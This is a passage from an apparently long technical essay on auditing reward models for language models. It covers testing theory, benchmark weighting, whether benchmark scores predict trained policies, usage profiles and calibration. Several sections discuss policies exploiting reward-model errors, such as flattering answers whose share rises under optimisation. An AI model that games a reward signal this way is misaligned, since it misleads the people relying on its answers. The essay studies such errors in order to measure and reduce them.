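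The number of tests also affects how evenly a tester should spread the effort. Frankl and colleagues fix the sum of the detection rates and ask how to divide it among the failure regions. Suppose the sum is 0.1 and there are two regions, with q equal to 0.01 and 0.001. By their formula, a tester with 22 tests or fewer should devote the whole sum to the more common region. With 101 tests the best division is about 61 to 39, and with 1,001 it is nearly equal. This is about the closest the model comes to an argument for equal coverage, but the argument is weak. The division equalises the chance of hitting each fault, whereas an equal-coverage tester runs the same number of tests in each category without knowing which categories contain the faults.

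### Cleanroom and the charge of false confidence

The most committed users of operational testing were the advocates of a development method called Cleanroom. Cobb and Mills promoted it in the same article that reproduced Adams's fault data. Cleanroom developers use formal methods, meaning mathematical reasoning about the code, to prevent faults, and they generally skip tests designed to find faults. They use operational testing to estimate reliability and to catch the remaining failures, which turn up in proportion to how often users would meet them.

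Frankl and colleagues report that experienced developers of software such as flight controls found the idea of no longer looking for faults deeply disturbing. Boris Beizer, a well-known writer on software testing, charged in 1995 that Cleanroom led to "false confidence". One ground for that charge is the usage profile, which depends on predicting what users will do. Chen and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Beizer that testers may have no rational basis for that prediction, in which case "it isn't even random testing, it's arbitrary testing". They also cite researchers who argued that software should cope with the rare inputs that a faithful profile almost never selects.

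Beizer's criticism is valid, but it also applies to fault-seeking. An operational test that finds no failures is misleading if the profile is wrong, as is a fault-seeking test that finds none because the tester looked in the wrong places. Even if the tester looked in the right places, a fault-seeking test doesn't estimate how often the program will fail in use.

The case for fault-seeking is much stronger for a system that already fails rarely. If a fault causes one failure in a million uses, a thousand operational tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A fault-seeking tester with d = 0.01 would almost certainly find it in the same number of tests. Hamlet and Taylor criticize partition testing but consider it the only way to attack rare catastrophic failures before they happen. Frankl and colleagues agree that fault-seeking is the only real hope of improving such a system further,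 but warn that the tester may find nothing, or only faults too rare to be worth repairing. Even if the tester succeeds, showing how reliable the system has become would take an infeasible amount of operational testing.

Frankl and colleagues judged the case studies on both sides of the dispute inconclusive, and thought that comparing parallel testing campaigns on the same software would be prohibitively expensive. The equivalent experiment should be cheaper for a reward model. A developer could retrain one copy on the errors found by operational testing and another on those found by fault-seeking, then compare the two on a fresh sample.

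### When the repair is retraining

Frankl and colleagues assume that testers notice every failure, that each repair removes exactly one failure region and creates no new failures, that the regions don't overlap, and that all failures matter equally. They present these assumptions as simplifications and doubt some of them even for ordinary software, and most seem less realistic for a reward model.

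The assumption about repairs is the least realistic. A programmer can often change a single line, but the developer of a reward model typically adds corrected comparisons to the training data and retrains, which adjusts parameters that many other scores depend on. Training against flattery in answers about dogs might also reduce it in answers about cats, or lower the scores of answers that are merely polite. The newer reward models that had overcorrected for length in Fein and colleagues' tests look like an example.

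It is easy to add imperfect repairs to the model. Suppose retraining removes a share s of a failure region and creates new failures with probability ε elsewhere. The repair lowers the overall failure probability only if

s · q > ε

Retraining that completely fixes a fault affecting one use in 100,000 still does more harm than good if it spoils one use in 10,000. This favours operational testing, which tends to find faults with a large q. But developers can retrain on hundreds of corrections at once, in which case all the repaired regions together should be weighed against the total damage.

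Failure regions also overlap. In the example about dogs and grapes, the flattering answer might score highly partly because of the compliment and partly because of the confident tone. It would then belong to two failure regions, so adding their probabilities would count it twice, and a repair that addresses only compliments may still leave it ranked first.

Errors also differ in how much they matter. Overscoring dangerous advice is worse than overscoring a dull recipe, and Shang and colleagues showed that some errors even help training. Frankl and colleagues' suggestion to analyse each level of severity separately would handle the differences in severity. It is harder to account for errors that help training, because whether an error does harm depends on the policy.

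The policy also undermines an assumption so natural for software that testers rarely need to state it, which is that faults do not change how people use the program. Fone Follower's customers don't send more faxes because the fax code is faulty. A policy does produce more flattering answers if the reward model overscores them. In the formula q(1 − q)^T, the first q measures how much the fault matters and the second measures how easily an operational test finds it. Operational testing is attractive because the two are equal. For a reward model they can differ, and the formula becomes

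q_after · (1 − q_before)^T

where q_before is the share of faulty answers in the sample that the auditor tests, and q_after is their share once the policy has been optimised. The flattering answer about grapes had a share of 0.001 in ordinary use and 0.63 after best-of-1000 selection. A hundred tests on ordinary answers would leave an expected 0.57 of the selected answers faulty, even with perfect repairs. A hundred fault-seeking tests with only a 5% chance each of hitting the flattering answer would leave about 0.004.

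## What do reward model benchmarks weight, and do their scores predict the trained policy?

A developer choosing between reward models can look up their scores on public benchmarks before running any tests. A benchmark is an audit someone else designed, with a fixed set of prompts and answers, a reference judgement for each, and an averaging rule that determines how much each kind of case counts. Researchers have also trained policies with different reward models and compared them to test whether a higher score leads to a better policy.

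### Equal weights by default

The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, appeared in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and its designers took many of the prompts from existing chatbot tests. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes its scores as close to saturation and notes that it favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Researchers still report RewardBench scores, but alongside results from newer tests.

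Malik and colleagues built its successor, RewardBench 2, from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished messages that people had sent to chatbots. The team filtered these messages for quality, sorted them by topic and chose the final set by hand, so their proportions don't reflect real use. For one domain they also added artificial constraints, such as answering without the letter "u". Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, written by a pool of 20 language models, so random guessing scores 25% on them. The "ties" domain has several right answers per prompt and its own scoring rule.

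Each of the six domains contributes a sixth of the final score, regardless of how many prompts it has. The table shows how this affects two of the systems that Malik and colleagues tested.

| Domain | Share of prompts | Share of final score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 25.5% | 16.7% | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| Precise instructions | 8.6% | 16.7% | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | 9.8% | 16.7% | 89.8 | 70.0 |
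| Safety | 24.1% | 16.7% | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Focus (answering the question asked) | 26.5% | 16.7% | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 5.5% | 16.7% | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| **Average, equal domains** | | | **79.5** | **76.7** |
| **Average, equal prompts** | | | **80.4** | **83.0** |

Gemini leads by almost three points under the official rule but trails by almost three if every prompt counts equally. Neither average weights prompts by actual usage. A tutoring service that gets mostly math questions would have good reason to prefer Gemini, but a general help desk might not.

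*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. One contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and pick the better one. Every vote counts equally, so common kinds of prompt count for more than rare ones. This is close to an audit weighted by the usage of Chatbot Arena's visitors. The match is only approximate because the team removed duplicates and potentially harmful conversations, and balanced the sample so that 20 language models appeared equally often.

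The other part of PPE tests whether a reward model can recognise correct answers. It has 2,555 prompts, about 500 from each of five standard tests covering knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, with 32 answers to each prompt. The team averaged the five results equally. They generally discarded prompts that the answering model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, so an easy question would be excluded even if people asked it every day.

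RMB, another benchmark from 2024, covers 49 scenarios, 37 on helpfulness and 12 on harmlessness, according to *CDRRM* (2026). Its prompts come from logged chatbot conversations, and language models supply both the answers and the reference judgements. A plain average over scenarios would give harmlessness 24% of the score, and averaging within each goal before combining the two equally would give it half, but neither weight is based on how often people make harmful requests.

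These benchmarks remained in use in late 2026. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) reports results on RewardBench 2, the correctness part of PPE, RMB, and JudgeBench, which contains hard factual and reasoning comparisons. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) uses eight test suites with 35,184 samples and takes an unweighted average over 16 subsets. Newer benchmarks cover narrower uses. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists one for long documents and one for individual users' preferences, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers research reports. Equal coverage is thus a common default, mostly as a by-product of how designers divided their material.

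### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues also tested whether PPE predicts how well a trained policy performs. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had nine reward models score them. For each reward model, they paired its top answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and trained a copy of the language model on the pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs and does not score new answers as the policy changes. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, and users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

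The starting model scored 1178 on the Arena's scale, and the best of the nine policies scored 1216. Four policies scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the starting model. A larger reward model did not always produce a better policy. One with 7 billion parameters produced a policy that scored 1204, while a 20-billion-parameter reward model from the same family produced a policy that scored 1173.

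PPE's correlation with the policies' results reached 0.77, and accuracy on the human votes was the best single predictor. The original RewardBench correlated negatively with the same results. But the comparison included only nine reward models, so the true value behind the 0.77 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The test also favored usage weighting, because the same website supplied the benchmark's votes, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts and the final judges.

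When Frick and colleagues ranked the reward models by their weakest categories instead of their average, the correlation with the trained policies' performance rose for nearly every metric and peaked at 0.80 for accuracy. This result favours neither usage weighting nor equal coverage. The researchers suggest that a language model can exploit a weakness in any domain during training, but their experiment gave the policies little chance to do so because DPO used only answers from the starting model. The improvement is also small given that they tested only nine reward models. If it holds up, an auditor should report the worst category next to any average.

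### Good at selection, poor at training

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger test of best-of-n selection. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual recall, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice between them revealed little about the reward model.

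They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the reward model scores new answers that the policy writes throughout training. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table groups the reward models by lineage (the model they started from) and by the prompts they learned from. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

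| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the policy's lineage, trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two of the policy's lineage, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three of another lineage | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three poor ones of the policy's lineage | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

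The benchmark identifies the poor reward models but is little help in comparing the rest. Among the nine in the top row, a gap of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 made no visible difference to the policy. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and result, calculated from the published figures, is about +0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO. The negative correlation partly reflects which reward models the team chose to include, but it shows how badly a developer could do by simply choosing the reward model with the highest score.

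The three reward models from another lineage were still closely related to the Tulu policy. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as the policy and differs only in its later training. They were also the best of the 17 at choosing among the starting policy's answers. A reward model can therefore rank a policy's current answers well and still be a poor guide once training changes them. The prompts differed too, so the change in the policy's answers may not fully explain the result. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to the developer's own policy, instead of using the finished reward model.

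Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a similar gap between two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The two scored 88.5 and 87.9 on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, 65.1 and 65.2 on PPE's human votes, and 74.7 and 74.1 on HelpSteer3. The team trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with each reward model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

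Lai and colleagues then used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare the two models' reasons for their correct verdicts with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, the reasons didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A reward model might, for example, pick the more sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. That verdict scores as correct on the benchmark, but rewarding replies for that reason could teach a policy to write bullet points.

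Across the reward models used to train policies, ordinary accuracy correlated with policy performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of cases with both the right verdict and a reason matching the reference explanation correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. This contrast probably overstates the new measure's advantage, because there were few reward models, their accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between 73% and 76%, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the matches. The measure also fails to predict the better policy in some closer comparisons. Ordinary training for correct verdicts lowered Qwen3-14B's share on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the resulting policy scored slightly higher, at 59.4 against 59.1.

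### Accuracy on exactly the right prompts

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already questioned whether accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons predicts performance. Shang and colleagues provide a more direct test. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and measured accuracy on the same prompts that they used for training. The prompt weights were therefore exactly right. Even so, the correlation between accuracy and improvement in the policy stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. (A separate reward model stood in for the true quality of the answers, so these figures depend on its judgement.)

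They also measured regret, the share of improvement a developer loses by choosing the most accurate reward model instead of the best one for training. If the best reward model would raise quality by 0.10 and the most accurate one would raise it by 0.07, the regret is 30%.

Shang and colleagues tried two changes to the accuracy measure. The more successful one doesn't count a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, because training usually won't make such an answer more common. In the question about dogs and grapes, the plain answer scored 0.8 and the hedged one 0.4. If the flattering answer had scored 0.6 instead of 0.9, it would still have beaten the hedged answer, but this measure would not count the error because 0.6 is below the policy's average of about 0.76. The change usually improved the correlation and reduced the regret, though prediction remained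 weak.

The other change gave more weight to comparisons between answers that the policy was likely to write. This resembles usage weighting applied to answers, and it didn't consistently help. But the weighting was mild, because Shang and colleagues used the average probability per token (a word or part of a word) instead of the probability of the whole answer, to avoid penalising long answers. If one 100-token answer is a million times less likely than another, it still gets 87% as much weight. Weighting by true frequency would give it almost no weight, and the experiment doesn't show what effect that would have.

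### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

Noam Razin and colleagues identified another reason in 2025, which Shang and colleagues summarise. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of a policy's answers, the policy has little to learn from, even if the ranking is perfect.

A simple case shows why. Suppose there is one prompt and every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y, r(y) its score, and V the policy's average score. Under the idealised training that Shang and colleagues analyse, the average score rises at the rate

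dV/dt = Σ π(y)² · (r(y) − V)² ≤ Σ π(y) · (r(y) − V)² = Var(r)

The inequality holds because no probability exceeds one. Var(r) is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers, and the policy's average score cannot rise faster than this variance.

Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have 100% ranking accuracy, but with the second, the share of good answers initially grows 40 times more slowly. A third reward model might use the same scores as the first but reverse them on one prompt in ten. Its accuracy is 90%, but average quality would initially rise 32 times faster than with the second model. In the long run, the policy would learn to give the bad answer on a tenth of prompts. Accuracy is therefore a better guide to where training ends up than to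 how quickly it gets there, which depends more on the spread between scores.

Multiplying every score by 40 would fix the narrow reward model in this example, but a single multiplier can't fix a reward model whose scores spread widely on some prompts and barely at all on others. The spread also depends on the policy, so training with the same reward model can be fast for one policy and slow for another.

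In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed set of answers, but during training it gave nearly the same score to all four answers in each group the policy wrote. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and produced the best policy in the comparison. The check covered only eight groups per judge, so it suggests but doesn't prove that the difference in variation explains the result. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports a related result in mathematics. On the policy's own answers, the paper's new reward tracked the true chance of being right about twice as closely as a standard judge did. This only partly improved the policy, because some groups of answers provided almost no usable signal under either reward.

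Score levels also matter when developers use a reward model to filter training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled answers to many prompts and selected the top-scoring answers, a fixed share of the total. This requires scores to be comparable between prompts, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure and ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't train for. In one set of experiments, the reward model with the best ranking accuracy selected worse answers than one trained to give each prompt the right average score.

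### Typos, translations and other realistic changes

Reward Auditor, a method by Zang and colleagues, also tests more than the ranking. It measures how ten realistic changes affect a reward model's confidence in the better answer. Five changes apply to the prompt, adding emphasis, odd punctuation, a stray username, a stray web link or typing errors. The other five apply to the answer and consist of synonyms, extra length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with formatting.

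For each comparison, the auditor records the confidence before and after the change and takes the difference. If the change has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The auditor therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a loss at least as large as the real one. If that happens c times in B shuffles, the p-value is

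p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

With 4 such cases in 9,999 shuffles, p is 0.0005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant with enough comparisons, so the auditor also reports an effect size, the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A reward model fails only if the loss is both significant and larger than a margin chosen in advance. Running ten tests on each reward model makes false alarms more likely, so Zang and colleagues corrected for that.

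They tested 26 reward models on comparisons from RM-Bench, another public benchmark. On ordinary chat, 22 of them lost a statistically significant amount of confidence when the answers were translated, and 20 did so when synonyms replaced key words. Mathematics and code were affected less than chat and safety. The top reward model on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, lost significant confidence in six of the ten tests. An older model from the same developer, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had no significant losses, although its RewardBench 2 score was about eight points lower.

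To test whether these weaknesses affect training, Zang and colleagues trained two policies with each of ten reward models, five with low measured risk and five with high. One policy was trained on clean data and the other on data with the changes added, and GPT-5 compared the two. The correlation between a reward model's measured risk and the win rate of the policy trained on changed data was −0.881. Choosing reward models from the extremes makes a strong correlation more likely, and the comparison measures how much the changed data harms a policy, not how good the policy is overall.

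Reward Auditor doesn't report how often these changes occur. A loss of confidence after a stray username counts as much as one after a translation, although a service with customers in thirty countries will handle translated answers far more often than stray usernames. An auditor could weight the ten results by how often each change appears in the service's logs, and keep the individual results to show where the reward model is weak.

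### What better prompt weights could repair

A benchmark can fail to predict the trained policy because it weights prompts wrongly, because its answers differ from the policy's, or because its metric ignores the size of the reward model's scores. Weighting by usage directly addresses only the first problem.

Some evidence suggests that the prompts matter. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, among reward models of the right lineage, the two trained on prompts that differed from the PPO prompts produced policies one to four points worse than the nine trained on matching prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores did not reflect this difference, which a benchmark weighted towards the PPO prompts might have detected. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, predicted best-of-n results in that domain slightly better than RewardBench 2 did, but the difference in correlation (0.70 against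 0.63) is too small to mean much.

A profile might also need to record who is asking. *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticises current benchmarks for measuring correctness or general usefulness instead of the preferences of different users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which judges answers by individual users' criteria, reports that its scores track policy quality much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do, for both best-of-n and PPO.

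But prompt weights are probably not the main problem. Shang and colleagues used exactly the right prompts and still found correlations below 0.4. Across Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with four other sets of scores, including both parts of PPE, despite their different weights. The three poor reward models inflate those correlations, but the benchmarks also missed the same failure. On PPE's human votes, the three reward models of another lineage scored between 63.2 and 63.5, level with the best of the nine that trained good policies.

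Reweighting prompts can't replace on-policy measurement, because it leaves the benchmark's answers unchanged. A short training run is one practical check. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes 100-step runs that differ only in the reward model, with independent evaluators judging the resulting policies.

Reweighting also cannot fix a metric that ignores the size of the scores. A reward model that scores good answers 0.51 and bad answers 0.49 would have perfect accuracy under any usage profile. An auditor could also record how widely the scores vary across the policy's answers to each kind of prompt. Weighting that spread by usage would show which common requests the policy is likely to learn slowly.

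## How would an auditor build a usage profile for a reward model?

An auditor can replace a benchmark's weights with frequencies from a particular product. The auditor first states what the reward model is used for, divides the prompts into strata, and estimates how often each stratum occurs. The auditor then samples answers from the right version of the policy, obtains reference judgements, and reports a weighted error with its uncertainty.

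Researchers have developed most of these steps for image classifiers, chatbots and groups of cooperating language models, and some have measured a reward model's errors during training. None weighted those errors by how often a product's customers send each kind of prompt, so the full procedure is untested. The human votes in PPE come close to this weighting, but only for visitors to one public website.

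### From a use to a set of frequencies

The reward model's use determines which prompts and answers belong in the audit.

| Use | Prompts to count | Answers to draw | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Prompts in the reinforcement learning set | The policy's answers at several points in training | Wrong rankings and overscored answers |
| Best-of-n selection | Customers' prompts | Groups of n answers from the released policy | A bad answer with the top score |
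| Data filtering | Prompts in the pool of data | Answers already in the pool | Scores that mean different things on different prompts |

The prompts used in training may not match what customers ask, so the auditor also has to decide which mix to use. Suppose half the training prompts concern coding but only a quarter of customers' prompts do. The auditor needs the training mix to see which of the reward model's errors the policy will learn from most, and the customers' mix to see how often people will encounter the results. An auditor who has both can report an error rate for each.

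Auditors must be able to identify each stratum from the prompt alone, or they can't count how often it appears in a log. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a chemical's web page and lists its official hazard statements. The paper separates chemicals with one hazard statement from those with several, but an operator can't tell which group a new request belongs to without already knowing the answer. For the same reason, "prompts where flattery would mislead the reward model" wouldn't work as a stratum, but "requests for feedback on the user's own writing" would.

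Good strata also separate prompts with different error rates. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) compared ways to choose test images for image classifiers. Sorting images by the classifier's own confidence worked very well when the classifier suited the new images and badly when it didn't, which is when an operator most needs the test. A better method was to pick images that together represented the activity in the network's last hidden layer. This needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. Reward models have hidden layers too, but the paper did not test any.

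Within each stratum, the auditor should draw real prompts at random instead of writing one example of each kind. Zhao treats the wordings and formats of a request as a second layer of the profile, with their own frequencies. He cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt format moved a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Format can therefore matter a lot, but the result doesn't show how often it causes failures in use, because that depends on the formats people choose.

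The simplest estimate of a stratum's frequency is its share of a usage log. Tunctürk and colleagues give an interval instead. If m of the M prompts in the log belong to the stratum, its expected share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight the auditor gives to not knowing the shares in advance. With s = 2, ten medical prompts in a log of 200 give an interval of 5.0% to 5.9%. This covers only doubt about the starting assumptions. The luck of which 200 prompts entered the log adds a standard error of about 1.5 points, and neither figure allows for a log that covers the wrong people.

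### Answers and judgements

For each sampled prompt, the auditor draws answers from a checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved at a particular point in training. The sampling settings should match those in real use, because settings that make answers more varied also produce more unusual answers.

An auditor can easily draw extra answers to the same prompt, but each adds less information than a new test would. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine chemicals ten times each to three language models. They got 267 usable results, which they estimated held as much information as somewhere between 9 and 267 independent ones.

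Reference judgements are usually the most expensive part. Zhao suggests that experts check a sample from each stratum while a language model or a set of rules labels the rest. The expert sample lets the auditor correct for the cheaper judge's mistakes. Let e be the reward model's true error rate, c the share of its errors that the judge catches, and f the share of its correct rankings that the judge wrongly marks as errors. Then

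observed error rate = e · c + (1 − e) · f

and therefore

e = (observed error rate − f) / (c − f)

Suppose c is 80% and f is 5%. A stratum with a true error rate of 4% will appear to have a rate of 8%, while one with a true rate of 30% will appear to have 27.5%. Without correction, the measured rate would be double the true rate in the better stratum and slightly below it in the worse one. The correction divides by 0.75, so it also increases sampling error by a third.

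These rates may differ between groups. A judge that spots bad recipes may miss bad medical advice, so Zhao asks how much expert checking each important group needs, and when an estimate from one group or language can be used for another. Comparing language models with each other can't replace expert checking, because models that share a bias will agree on the same wrong verdict.

### One audit with three kinds of prompt

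Suppose a chatbot's prompts are 70% everyday advice, 25% coding and 5% medical. An auditor compares two reward models, A and B, on pairs of answers from the current policy. The error rates below are invented.

| Stratum | Share of use | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 70% | 4% | 12% |
| Coding | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| Medical | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| **Average, equal weights** | | **14.7%** | **8.7%** |
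| **Average, weighted by use** | | **6.8%** | **10.7%** |

B scores better when the categories are weighted equally, and A when they are weighted by usage. Both averages are correct. A makes fewer errors on the prompts this chatbot receives, but it misjudges 30% of the medical pairs. This barely shows in the usage-weighted average, because medical prompts contribute only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. Neither average accounts for severity, such as how much worse a medical error is than a bad recipe.

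These rates would really be estimates from a sample. If stratum k has a share wₖ of use, an error rate eₖ and nₖ labelled pairs, the standard error of the usage-weighted figure is

SE = √( Σ wₖ² · eₖ(1 − eₖ) / nₖ )

With 1,000 labels for model A, the auditor could split them equally or in proportion to use.

| | Equal split | Proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for everyday advice, coding, medical | 333, 333, 333 | 700, 250, 50 |
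| Standard error of the usage-weighted figure | 0.87 points | 0.77 points |
| Standard error of the medical figure | 2.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 95% range for the medical figure | 25% to 35% | 17% to 43% |

The equal split makes the overall figure slightly less precise and the medical figure much more precise. If the developer's limit for medical errors were 20%, the equal split would show that A exceeds it, while the proportional split would be inconclusive. A proportional split would need about 6,700 labels to reach the same medical precision.

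How an auditor samples cases therefore doesn't determine how much each case counts in the result. An auditor can sample the strata equally and still report a usage-weighted error by multiplying each stratum's error rate by its share of use and adding the results. It would be a mistake to divide the total errors in an equal sample by 1,000 and report the result, 14.7%, as a usage figure, because it is the equal-weight average.

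Splitting prompts by topic improves the overall precision only slightly. Without strata, 1,000 random prompts would give a standard error of 0.80 points, against 0.77 for the proportional split. Stratified sampling removes only the variation between strata, and most of the variation here is within them, since A gets some everyday questions right and others wrong. Separating topics is still worthwhile because it lets the auditor see the medical problem.

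The size of the log matters fairly little. Estimating the three shares from only 200 prompts would raise the standard error of the proportional design from 0.77 to about 0.88 points, and with 10,000 prompts the increase would be negligible. But even a large log from last year's customers could give a wrong estimate if usage has changed since then.

### Why the profile moves during training

The example used answers from the current policy. If training later raised A's error rate on everyday advice from 4% to 10%, its usage-weighted error would rise from 6.8% to 11.0%, above B's original 10.7%, even if customers asked the same questions. B's error might also have changed by then. The two reward models would train different policies, so the auditor would need new answers from both policies.

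Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the change in accuracy with a toy task in which the policy chooses points on a plane instead of writing text. Their first reward model ranked the starting policy's choices accurately. As the policy changed, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. They measured the decline in accuracy directly only in this task. For their language model experiments, they report how good the final policies were but not how accurate the reward models remained.

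They propose a way to adapt a reward model without collecting new answers or labels. It uses importance weighting, which gives more weight to old pairs that the new policy is more likely to write. For a pair of answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the weight is

w = [π_new(y₁ | x) · π_new(y₂ | x)] / [π_old(y₁ | x) · π_old(y₂ | x)]

An auditor could use the same weights to turn an old audit into an estimate for a new policy. In theory this works because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, but it can fail badly in a finite sample. In the example about dogs and grapes, the flattering answer made up 0.1% of ordinary answers and 63% after best-of-1000 selection. A sample of 1,000 ordinary answers would contain no flattering ones about 37% of the time, and reweighting can't correct for their absence. If the sample contained one or two, they would carry most of the weight,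 and by the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 old labels would be about as informative as two or three new ones.

Long answers make the problem worse because small differences per token multiply. If a new policy makes every token of two 100-token answers 5% more likely, the pair's weight is about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore keep the weights close to 1. With the settings in their main language model experiments, no pair can have a weight above about 1.002, and a pair that has become a billion times less likely still has a weight of about 0.98. As a result, the reward model learns from almost the same mix of pairs as before.

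The final policies did improve. With a small language model that summarises online posts, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. But the method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without any reweighting. The theory explains well why an old audit goes out of date, but the experiments give an auditor little reason to rely on reweighted old pairs. Drawing new answers at each checkpoint is safer, and using the same prompts each time makes the effect of the changed answers easier to see.

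### Measuring errors on the policy's own answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor had a complete record of how the reward model was used in one training run, so they did not have to sample. The run had 100 steps, each with 32 mathematics problems and eight answers per problem, and they checked the reward for all 25,600 answers against an answer key.

Their reward is an estimated probability that the answer is correct, so they could measure calibration, which is how closely those estimates match the facts. They sorted the answers into ten bins by estimated probability and compared the average estimate in each bin with the share of its answers that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, so it already accounts for use. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct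 answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Measured during training | New reward | Standard judge built on the same language model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Ranks the only correct answer of eight first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

Lower is better in the first two rows. Both rewards were slightly too low on average, and the gap for the new reward stayed nearly constant throughout training. The two researchers had calibrated both rewards beforehand on 1,024 answers from four other language models. The new reward's calibration therefore carried over reasonably well to a policy it had never scored. The last row covers the hardest groups that still contained a correct answer. Even the better reward ranked a wrong answer first in about four of every ten such groups, which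 an auditor could not have seen from the overall averages.

Changing the prompts had a larger effect than changing the policy. The new reward became overconfident in the run that used only the 1,758 hardest of the 5,584 problems. Its average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the reward had been calibrated on problems of mixed difficulty, and that calibration didn't carry over to a set where most answers were wrong.

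They suggested recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems but had not yet tried it. On a fixed set of coding answers, a similar method using 100 labels from the same domain cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. This is a good reason to stratify by difficulty as well as topic, and to check calibration in each stratum.

The evidence is narrow because it comes from one run per reward with one small policy, all in mathematics. The researchers' own company also built the reward model. Without an answer key, a person checking 25,600 answers at a minute each would need more than 400 hours, so most auditors will have to check a sample.

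### When the profile is uncertain

A new product has no usage log, and an existing log may not reflect future use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for handling this uncertainty, called HIP-LLM. It groups tasks into subdomains, such as two kinds of coding problem, and subdomains into domains, such as coding and reasoning. A domain's success rate is the average of its subdomains' rates, weighted by usage, and the overall rate is the average of the domains' rates, weighted the same way. The weights can be fixed numbers or probability distributions that represent uncertainty about future use.

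One experiment changed only the mix of two reading tests. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. The table weights the reported accuracies of two language models by three different mixes.

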